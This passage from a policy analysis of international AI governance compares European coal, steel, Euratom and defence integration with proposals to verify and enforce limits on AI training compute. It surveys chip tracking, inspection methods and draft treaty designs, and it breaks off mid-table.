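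Economic pressure carries less risk of war but works unevenly against great powers. The very broad sanctions on Russia since 2022 have not ended its war. Advanced AI may be more vulnerable to sanctions than an ordinary economy because few companies make the chips and machinery it needs. Yet most of those companies are in the United States or allied countries such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. A chip embargo would seriously threaten China. To impose one on the United States, the authority would have to persuade American allies to stop supplying it, and some of them rely on American protection. China would have little reason to join an authority whose main means of enforcement short of war worked only against China.

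## European integration and the rejected European army

In 1952, France and Germany, which had fought three wars in seventy years, placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could overrule both of them. The Security Council has never been able to bind its strongest members in this way. The coal and steel authority is the best example of former enemies accepting a supranational body. The same governments also tried to merge their armies, but that plan failed.

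### Why coal and steel

Guns, tanks, warships and railways needed steel, and making steel took coal, much of it from the Ruhr in western Germany. After 1945 the Allies capped German steel production and supervised the Ruhr. France worried about what would happen when those controls ended.

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling the two industries instead. His declaration, reprinted in Beers and Politics' *The birth of Europe*, called for a High Authority whose decisions would bind France, Germany and any other country that joined, and which would lay the groundwork for a European federation. Schuman argued that a shared industry would make war between France and Germany materially impossible, because neither could secretly use its mines and mills to rearm.

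The idea resembles the 1946 American plan for uranium, in which controlling a material would spare inspectors from judging a government's intentions. But Schuman's plan required less, because firms and governments kept their mines and mills and the High Authority regulated them.

It would also give France reliable access to German coal. West Germany, whose heavy industry was already under foreign control, would exchange that control for a system in which France accepted the same rules. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined them. The Historical Archives of the European Union's *Communauté européenne du charbon et de l'acier. Haute Autorité* describes the aim as a common market in "strategic resources" with fair access to the sources of production.

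### What the High Authority could order

The High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from any country, and it decided by majority. Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951), governments chose eight members by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. All nine served six-year terms and could not take instructions from any government.

The High Authority could tax coal and steel output at up to 1% of its value, so it did not depend on governments for money. It could demand information from companies and send officials to check it, with the same powers as each country's own tax inspectors. It could also break up cartels, block mergers, set production quotas in a slump, and allocate coal in a shortage.

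The High Authority needed the consent of a Council of ministers, one from each country, to use the strongest of these powers. Four votes out of six were enough if at least one came from a country producing at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. A three-to-three split was also enough if both large producers voted in favour and the High Authority insisted on its proposal. France and West Germany could therefore block a proposal only by acting together.

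A few decisions required the ministers to agree unanimously, including how to share out scarce coal. If they could not agree on that, the High Authority divided the supply itself, so a deadlock did not prevent a decision. Snapback in the Iran deal worked similarly, though the great powers still had to carry out the result.

Governments and companies could challenge the High Authority before a court of seven judges. Its decisions stayed in force during the case unless the court suspended them, so a company could not gain time simply by appealing. The treaty also set maximum fines for companies:

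| Violation | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| Withholding or falsifying information | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day it continued |
| Producing more than a quota allowed | The value of the excess output |
| Disobeying production or delivery orders in a shortage | Twice the value of the goods not made or diverted |
| Illegal pricing | Twice the value of the sales, or four times for a repeat offence |

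The High Authority relied on member states to collect its fines because it had no police of its own. Each government named a minister to certify that the Authority's decision was authentic, but the minister could not reconsider whether the company deserved the fine. The country's legal system then enforced the decision like a domestic debt, so a steelmaker that refused to pay was defying its own country's courts as well as the High Authority in Luxembourg.

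Governments that broke the rules faced weaker penalties. The High Authority could declare a government in breach and set it a deadline, and the government could appeal to the court. After that, the High Authority could, with the approval of two-thirds of the Council, withhold money it owed the country or let other members discriminate against its coal and steel. If neither measure worked, the High Authority could only take the matter back to the Council.

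In practice the member governments kept a good deal of control. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked the Council to let it declare a crisis and limit production, and the Council refused. But in 1980 the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's powers, won the Council's consent for compulsory steel quotas. It kept them for most of the decade and fined companies that exceeded them. Regulators can apparently limit the output of a strategic industry across several countries, at least when governments want to save that industry from ruinous competition.

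### Who owns Europe's plutonium

In 1957 the same six states created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Its rules for nuclear material go further than those for coal. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes the Community the legal owner of "special fissile materials", such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Power companies and governments that properly acquire these materials may use and consume them without limit, as long as they follow the rules on inspection, supply and safety.

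The consolidated version also gives a Euratom agency the first option to buy nuclear material produced in member states and the exclusive right to sign contracts for supplying it. Users can apply to buy abroad themselves if the agency cannot deliver in a reasonable time or charges far too much. Companies now mostly negotiate their own deals, and the agency approves them.

Euratom's inspectors have unusually strong rights. They may at any time see any place, record or person they need in order to check that nobody has diverted material from its declared use. If someone refuses them entry, the European Commission asks the president of the EU's court for an order, and the president has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The national authorities must then get the inspectors in, and the whole procedure should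 take less time than the standoff in which Iraq kept inspectors in a car park.

The Commission can punish a company by taking away its nuclear material or by putting the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel maker under outside management after the company mistakenly shipped nuclear material to the United States. It cannot impose these penalties on a government, which it can only take to court.

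Euratom also has a large exception for material that a state is processing for defence or keeping in a military establishment, which its inspections do not cover. Community ownership extends only to material subject to inspection, so the plutonium in a French bomb belongs to France. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, two years after Euratom began work, without having to leave the organisation. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but as part of the settlement that ended its occupation.

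An AI authority modelled on Euratom could gain good inspection rights over commercial data centres but have no access to military ones. A government could then avoid inspection of a data centre by doing little more than relabelling it as military.

### The army France proposed and then refused

After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States demanded West German troops to help defend Europe. France did not want a German army five years after the Second World War, so its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army instead, in which Germans would serve without having a national army of their own.

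The six coal and steel states signed the treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. According to the translation in the US Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), members would no longer be allowed to keep national armed forces, with exceptions such as police, troops for overseas territories and a bodyguard for the head of state. All other troops would wear a common uniform. A nine-member Commissariat, much like the High Authority, would train and supply them and run a common budget.

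Each basic unit of ground troops would come from one country, and an army corps would combine units from several. Pleven originally wanted to mix nationalities in much smaller formations. Larger national units were easier to command, but a country could take them back more easily if the Community broke up.

The treaty would have controlled weapons technology as well as soldiers. Nobody could have made, imported or exported military equipment, built prototypes of it or done technical research on it without a licence from the Commissariat. The equipment covered ranged from machine guns to atomic weapons. In "strategically exposed areas", which in practice meant West Germany, licences for the most dangerous items would have required every government's agreement. The court could have fined an illegal producer up to 50 times the value of the goods, and more for a serious or repeated offence. The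 usual maximum fine for unlicensed research would have been $100,000, rising to $1 million. Few proposals for AI would regulate military research so closely.

Even so, the Community would not have had full control of its own army. The governments would have had to agree unanimously on the total budget and each country's share. In wartime the troops would have come under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general. If a member broke the treaty, the Commissariat could have taken it to court, but there was no plan to use the common army to make it comply. The army was meant to defend its members against the Soviet Union, and it would have restrained them mainly by leaving them without armies of their own.

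Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany ratified the treaty. In France, Gaullists objected to the loss of sovereignty, Communists objected to an alliance against the Soviet Union, and many others still feared German soldiers, even in a European army. Because Britain refused to join, France would have only smaller partners to help it balance Germany. France also needed troops to hold its empire, and in 1954 it had just lost a major battle in Indochina. It could ask for its troops back in an overseas emergency, but only NATO's commander could approve their release.

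The danger that had prompted the plan also seemed smaller now that Stalin had died and the Korean War had stopped. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France tried to negotiate changes that would keep more power with national governments, but the other five countries would not accept them. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to postpone ratification indefinitely, without voting on the treaty itself.

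West Germany joined NATO the next year with a national army, which the French proposal had been meant to prevent. The treaty is still technically open for ratification, and in April 2025 an Italian deputy introduced a bill to ratify it. The European Union, which grew out of the coal and steel community, has no army.

### How the EU made Poland pay

The EU enforces its laws without an army or police force of its own. The Commission first writes to a government it suspects of a violation, then takes it to the EU's court if the problem continues. If the government ignores the judgment, the court can fine it. National judges also apply EU law in ordinary cases, even against their own government.

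Poland tested this system. A 2017 law set up a chamber that could discipline judges, and critics said the government was using it to intimidate them. The EU's court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber in April 2020 and issued a broader suspension order in July 2021. When Poland failed to comply, the court fined it €1 million a day from that autumn. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. In 2022 Poland replaced the chamber with another that only partly satisfied the court, which halved the fine in April 2023. By the time the fines stopped that June, they had cost Poland more than half a billion euros.

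The violation was public and the Commission could collect the fine without Poland's help, so the probabilities of detection and action were both close to 1. Poland still did not fully comply. The fine came to €365 million a year, less than 0.1% of Poland's GDP, and the government evidently valued its hold over the courts more than that.

Withholding money put more pressure on Poland than the fines did. The EU had set aside about €35 billion in grants and loans to help Poland recover from the pandemic, nearly a hundred times a year's fines. The Commission made most of it conditional on reforms to protect judges' independence, which probably helps explain why the government abolished the chamber. But the larger change came only after that government lost power in the 2023 election, for many reasons besides the frozen funds. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion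 in recovery and regional funds. It based this decision largely on the new government's plans, since most of the necessary laws had not yet been passed.

The EU enforced its rules over Poland's objections, and nobody threatened war. This worked because Poland wanted to stay in the EU and expected to receive far more from it than it paid in. Enforcement was slow, however. Nearly four years passed between the first order and the release of the money, and the dispute had begun earlier. A member that dislikes the rules enough can also leave, as Britain did.

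The case also shows a weakness in enforcing rules through national institutions. In October 2021 Poland's constitutional court, which critics said the government controlled, ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. A government that captures its courts can therefore remove part of the system meant to restrain it. An AI authority that relied on American and Chinese courts would have this problem from the start in China, where courts answer to the Communist Party. The United States would pose a different problem, because Congress can override an earlier treaty in American courts by passing a new law.

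### Conditions the United States and China lack

The coal and steel community had advantages besides good design. Germany had lost the war, and foreign armies still occupied it, so accepting a supranational authority increased its freedom. France could also impose terms in 1950 that it could not have imposed on an undefeated Germany. The United States and China, by contrast, would give up freedom they already have by accepting one.

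Both countries also had American protection. The United States had joined NATO in 1949 and kept troops in Germany, so France would not have had to face Germany alone if it had misjudged it. The United States was therefore doing much of what Hobbes expected of a sovereign. This weakens the European case as evidence for a common enforcer, because the members did not have to create their own. The United States and China have no stronger third state to protect either from the other.

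Similar political systems also helped. All six members were parliamentary democracies with courts that could rule against the government, and their leaders could expect the others to honour a judgment even after a change of government. China and the United States lack this shared basis for trusting each other's courts.

Trade is the condition for integration that the United States and China most clearly share. Both profit from selling to each other, and AI depends on an international supply chain. But France and West Germany pooled their coal because they wanted to buy and sell it, whereas the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China because it fears what China might do with them. A community built on shared supply would require the United States to reverse that policy.

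The failure of the European army shows that these conditions were not enough by themselves. The same six countries, with a weak Germany, American protection and similar political systems, failed to merge their armies two years after pooling their coal. Merging armies offered no comparable gain from trade, and governments keep their armies as a last resort. American protection also worked against the plan, because NATO gave France another way to get German troops without giving up control of its own.

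Even the voting rules would be hard to transfer. France accepted that West Germany and three smaller countries could outvote it, partly because those countries did not form a German bloc. China would see Japan, Britain and the Netherlands as American allies, much as the Soviet Union saw the majority at the UN in 1946. China would probably demand that any decision have both Chinese and American support, which would give each country a veto again.

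### Does pooling one material at a time work?

European integration is a partial answer to the objection that rivals who could build an enforcer would not need one. In 1950 French leaders did not trust what Germany might become, so they had reason to bind it while they could. They started with an industry in which a bad decision would cost money and jobs but not leave France defenceless. Cooperation then spread to nuclear energy, general trade and, for many members, a single currency.

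European integration never produced a body that could coerce a state by force. The High Authority could fine companies from the beginning, but the European court could not fine governments until 1993. It first did so in 2000, when it fined Greece over a rubbish dump in Crete.

The repeated game shows why early success may not carry over to the last stage. With the payoffs used earlier for small stages, cooperation can hold when a government's weight on the future, δ, is at least one third. If the final stage puts the army or the most capable AI systems under common control, and cheating there yields 12 instead of 4, δ must be at least (12 − 3)/(12 − 1), or about 0.82. A government with δ = 0.7 would keep an agreement on coal for decades and still refuse to give up its army. Years of cooperation might raise δ or reduce the gain from cheating, but in Europe they have not yet done so enough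 to bring armies under common control.

Stopping short of a common army mattered less in Europe because coal and steel were worth pooling anyway and the United States protected the members. By the time the coal and steel community began work, nuclear weapons had also made coal and steel less decisive in a war between great powers. Fissile material was decisive, and the members pooled only the civilian part and let France keep the military part.

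Some proposals would apply the Community's decision-making to compute, which resembles both coal and plutonium. It is a commercial good that companies in many countries want, like coal, so shared access could reward members for obeying the rules. But it might also give its owner a military advantage that no fine could offset, as plutonium might. Pooling might therefore begin with civilian data centres and establish useful habits of inspection. To prevent a decisive advantage, the United States and China would also have to include their military computing, and Europe's governments never made an equivalent concession.

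## How far limits on AI could be verified

To enforce a limit on computing power, inspectors would have to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are computing. Sceptics doubt this is possible, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips run a bank's chatbot or train a banned model. Some of the necessary methods already work, but others exist only as designs. All of them become less effective as developers learn to train models with fewer chips.

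### The size of a banned training run

Most proposals limit the number of calculations used to train a model, since these require chips, which are expensive physical objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for instance, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations.

Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Training never keeps a chip fully busy. At 40% use it does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations needs

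10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chip-days. A developer with 1,000 chips would finish in 29 days. With 16 chips, the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, the run would take about five years.

According to the draft, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 H100s would cost around $31 million. Many governments and companies could afford that. The training run would also leave little time for a response. The snapback procedure for Iran gave the Security Council 30 days just to hold a vote.

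### Tracing chips from the factory

Chips are easiest to count where companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. Inspectors at these few places could record each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. If this tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. But China also makes AI chips, so an agreement would need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

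No international register of chips exists. The United States tries to track exported chips to keep them out of China, but it loses track of some. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a sales network in which chips pass from Nvidia to server builders and distributors, and then to many small resellers around the world. Tracking every sale through paperwork is impractical, and smugglers can forge the paperwork. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

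Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheap test that nobody uses yet. An inspector picks a chip's serial number at random, and the owner has a day or two to send that chip to a nearby American embassy. An owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is. It sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer. Making it seem nearer is harder, but a cheat could extract the key and use it in a machine close to the server, or take over the server. The method also cannot locate chips stored in a crate or a warehouse.

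Engineers have tested a rudimentary version of location tracking on H100s, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology. A bill called the Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. The American chip industry's association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher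 curbs on Nvidia*, but it was not yet law.

Under an export rule, Nvidia would run the servers that check its customers' chips. A treaty would need servers that both sides trusted, because China would be very unlikely to let an American company track the chips in Chinese data centres.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Tracking new chips does not locate those that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Someone who gathered 10,000 of those could finish the example run in about three days.

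Large sites are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need big cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

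Electricity records have the same limit. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. Millions of businesses use a hundredth as much power. The 1,000-chip project that could finish in a month would draw about one megawatt, so it would probably go unnoticed unless someone disclosed it.

These figures rest on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten say, inspectors could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A military base would be an obvious place for one because it already has guards, fences and a large power supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,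 prefer to rely mainly on tracking chips, and think that secret data centres may be hard to find.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can visit a data centre once they know where it is, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as usable today. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with a register and make a sample of switched-on chips transmit their identities, which dummy chips could not do. They could then leave cameras in tamper-evident boxes, as nuclear inspectors do. Live video from the owner's staff would be cheaper, but AI can now fake live video, so an inspector would have to ask the staff to do something unpredictable, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

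Counting chips does not show what they are computing. One answer is to limit the traffic between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its internal numbers, while chips that serve customers mostly send out text. For a model with 100 billion internal numbers at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. That exchange would take more than five hours over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second, but the same link could carry a great deal of text.

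Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. One group could still complete the example run on its own in about 226 days, so inspectors would need some other check during that time.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also looks at traffic, but at the link between a whole data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The design would spare the two sides from having to agree on a processor they both trusted.

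Another method is to rerun samples of the work:

1. The operator logs every job and gives inspectors fingerprints of the code, the data and the model at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors pick parts of the log at random.
3. The operator supplies the code and data for those parts to a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak them.
4. Inspectors run the work again there and check that the results match the fingerprints.
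5. They add up the chip time in the log to see whether enough is missing for a banned run.

Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips hides the example run in a month of honest work, where it takes up 1% of the chip time. If inspectors rerun 300 randomly chosen chip-days, the probability that they pick at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Spreading the run over a year would cut the run's share to 0.08%, and inspectors would need nearly 3,800 samples for the same probability. In both cases they would rerun only about one chip-day in 10,000.

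The weak point is the separate data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The method also detects violations only after they happen. By the time inspectors find a false entry in last month's log, the model may already exist and have been copied.

Monitors attached to the chips could act sooner. The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie proposed could take snapshots of a chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and block connections to other chips. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still listed such methods as unfinished. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the fallback is to cut the power and check that it stays off. That works, but owners would resist losing the use of their chips.

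### Whistleblowers, spies and the Soviet germ weapons

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal violations that inspecting machines does not. The draft treaty estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview a good share of them. A protected channel for whistleblowers would cost little and could expose almost any kind of violation.

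The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how hard it can be to detect violations in a closed society. The Soviet Union signed the ban on such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which did secret weapons research behind a civilian front of vaccine and drug production. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

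The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, much as the same chips can do permitted or banned work. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect facilities, so the United States never proved its suspicions about the Soviet programme. The programme's size did not guarantee a leak either. If 30,000 people worked in it for 15 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one senior defector in 450,000 working years. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people for a few months. Employees of American companies talk to journalists much more freely than Soviet scientists could, so whistleblowers would probably expose American cheating faster than Chinese cheating.

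The methods differ a good deal in how ready they are.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **On-site inspection** | Usable now, if the host agrees | Takes many inspectors |
| **Satellites and power records** | In use | Miss most sites below about 10 megawatts |
| **Whistleblowers and espionage** | In use | Work poorly in closed societies |
| **Register of new chips** | Feasible, but no international one exists | Misses chips already sold |
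| **Location by signal delay** | Tested, with commercial use starting | Stolen keys and chips in storage |
| **Limits on links between chips** | Needs changes to existing equipment | Training methods that exchange little data |
| **Rerunning declared work** | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Finds violations late |
| **Secure monitors on chips** | In development | Tampering |

### Fewer chips for the same result

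A limit of 10²⁴ operations controls a given capability only as long as reaching that capability takes that many operations. The draft treaty relies on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been falling by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the example run would need one twenty-seventh as many operations, and 16 chips could do it in 67 days instead of five years.

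The rate is uncertain. The range Ho and colleagues gave corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year from models released between 2023 and 2025, in a LessWrong post he described as quick and possibly mistaken. His figures include improvements made after the main training run. They probably also include gains from training small models on the output of larger ones, and those gains would slow if a treaty stopped anyone from training the larger models.

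| Efficiency gain per year | 16 chips after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.8 times** | 1,005 days | 558 days | 310 days |
| **3 times** | 603 days | 201 days | 67 days |
| **5.3 times** | 341 days | 64 days | 12 days |
| **16 times** | 113 days | 7 days | 11 hours |
| **60 times** | 30 days | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

The last rows hold only if very fast gains continue for years, which is doubtful. But even if gains were only threefold a year, a treaty could not keep the same limit for long.

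The main danger is that, after three years, a training run just inside the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that once took 27 times as much computation. Matching a model that took 10²⁴ operations is less of a concern, since developers have already released models that took several times as many. To hold capability steady, the treaty would have to lower its limit every year, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers.

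The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. It cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. But research is harder to police than training because much of it needs only a few people and modest equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan what people ask AI models to do, and reviewing training data for banned improvements. But researchers could disguise their requests, and the scanning would expose a huge amount of legitimate private work.

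Developers can also split training over many sites. A government with 1,000 chips could spread them over 63 locations with no more than 16 in each. Slow connections would once have made this useless. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small model on eight separate groups of machines that exchanged 500 times less data than usual, and got about the same result. The next year, Prime Intellect trained a larger model on machines on three continents, using roughly 6% of the operations in the example. As these methods improve, limits on the size of individual sites or on the links between them will achieve less. A register of chips would still work, which is a strong argument for starting one early.

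Limits on training do not restrict models that already exist. A developer can improve a finished model with a relatively small amount of further training, get better answers by letting it compute for longer, and run many copies at once. To control these uses, inspectors would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's files inside one heavily secured data centre and monitoring it closely. This method cannot work for models that companies have released for anyone to download.

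### When inspection exposes too much

Governments may refuse even a verification method that works. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that states usually fail to agree on arms control because any inspection good enough to catch cheating also reveals information that would help an enemy.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds and τ the chance that the other state detects it if it does not. *S* is what the two states together save by having a deal, *k* is the cost of arming, and *W* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than it would be if caught and punished. With δ as the weight on the future, a deal can deter cheating only if

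δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*W* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the cheater can lose if the deal ends, discounted and multiplied by τ, the chance that the other state finds out. Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, *S* is 1, *k* is 0.1 and *W* is 4. Then τ has to be at least 0.61. If *W* rises to 8, the temptation is 1.34, but the left side cannot exceed 0.9 even with perfect detection. So if the expected advantage from a weapon is large enough, inspection alone cannot sustain the deal.

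Coe and Vaynman's second condition is that inspection must not shift the balance of power so far that the inspecting state would rather attack or race than keep the deal. If the probability of detection has to reach 0.61, but inspection that raises it above 0.5 would show the inspector how to destroy its rival's forces, no deal is acceptable to both states.

Inspections to verify an arms agreement can also expose a country's military weaknesses. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain refused them because they would have revealed its own weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Saddam Hussein later obstructed inspectors partly because he thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him, and his obstruction contributed to the 2003 Iraq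 War.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems look alike and are spread through the whole economy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that an inspector checking an AI model might have to see its code, its training data and how the armed forces use it. They propose that leading states and companies agree to mark military AI, for example with separate hardware or detectable watermarks, so that outsiders could tell it apart from civilian AI. Marking might help verify a limit on weapons, but it would not help much with a limit on superintelligence, which could be just as dangerous in a company's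 unmarked data centre.

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, but think a project to build superintelligence would be different. It would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can already see, and it would not yet be part of the wider economy. Governments could keep military work out of those data centres so that inspectors learned less. But this argument depends on training staying large and concentrated, and they concede that efficiency gains or training across many sites would make control harder.

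Technical methods can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets by checking a narrow fact and revealing little else. A location check can show that a chip is still in the right country without revealing which building it is in. Inspectors checking limits on links between chips need physical access but don't need to see any code. A secure processor could report only whether a job matched its declaration. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these tools raise τ while giving away less military information. But a spy agency that took control of a device that can read a chip's memory could use it to steal a model, so each government would want to take the device apart before installing it.

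### What a global body would add

The United States and China could do much of this themselves, as Washington and Moscow did with missiles. Each could send inspectors to the other's data centres and run its own satellites. A global body would help most with other countries. Much of the chip supply chain is in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and Chinese companies have used American chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to train models. If the United States and China inspected only each other, they would miss chips that either had placed abroad, as well as any third country's project. According to an estimate in the draft treaty, if only those two stopped, another country might catch up with them in a couple of years. One register covering all members would also make it harder to count the same chip in two places.

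An international inspectorate could also pool intelligence from different governments. Suppose three governments each have a 30% chance of noticing a secret site. If their methods are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In practice they would often miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. Governments also hesitate to publish evidence of cheating when doing so would reveal how they got it. They could instead pass a tip privately to the inspectorate, which could visit the site and announce what its own staff found.

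A weaker but still valid argument for a global body is that it could keep each rival's secrets from the other. It could run the data centre for rerunning samples and the servers for checking locations, so that neither rival held the other's code. But its employees might spy for their home countries, and American intelligence did use the inspections in Iraq for spying. The two rivals could instead run the equipment jointly, with each checking the other's components.

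These tasks require an inspectorate but not an army. Some supranational power would still be useful, because a suspected government could otherwise refuse an inspection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's executive council vote to stop it. No government used this right in the treaty's first quarter-century, even when governments publicly accused each other of cheating.

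## Two designs for an AI authority

An inspectorate can find a secret data centre but cannot shut it down, and two recent designs set out who would. A draft treaty from 2025 would stop progress towards superintelligence and leave enforcement to its members. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a plan from 2026, would put most of the world's advanced chips under a joint organisation, and both the organisation and individual states could halt a dangerous project.

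### What the draft treaty would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, has published two versions of the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a research paper with a revised text. Both set the same limits on the number of calculations used in training.

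| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Allowed without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if the agency knows in advance and does not object |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Some models already in use are above the ban's limit. The paper puts DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ training operations and estimates that 50 to 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty would let people keep using them but stop developers from improving them much. The agency could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

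Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, so the treaty sets the limit well below the level its drafters consider dangerous. It also presumes that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would have to prove the size of the run but not its purpose. Under the Baruch Plan, inspectors similarly would not have had to prove the purpose of an unlicensed uranium mine.

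Governments would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-class chips and move it to a declared site. After that, they would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The 120-day deadline looks too short because, according to an appendix to the paper, governments would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but the smallest clusters only in the second year.

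### Majority vote or two vetoes

The two versions of the treaty differ most on who would be in charge. The web draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a secretariat and a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect ten other states for two-year terms. No state would have a veto. The council would seek consensus on rule changes, but if it reached none within 24 hours, it would decide by a majority vote of those present. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to tighten a limit over American and Chinese objections.

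In the paper, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both have to agree to any decision.

| | Web draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
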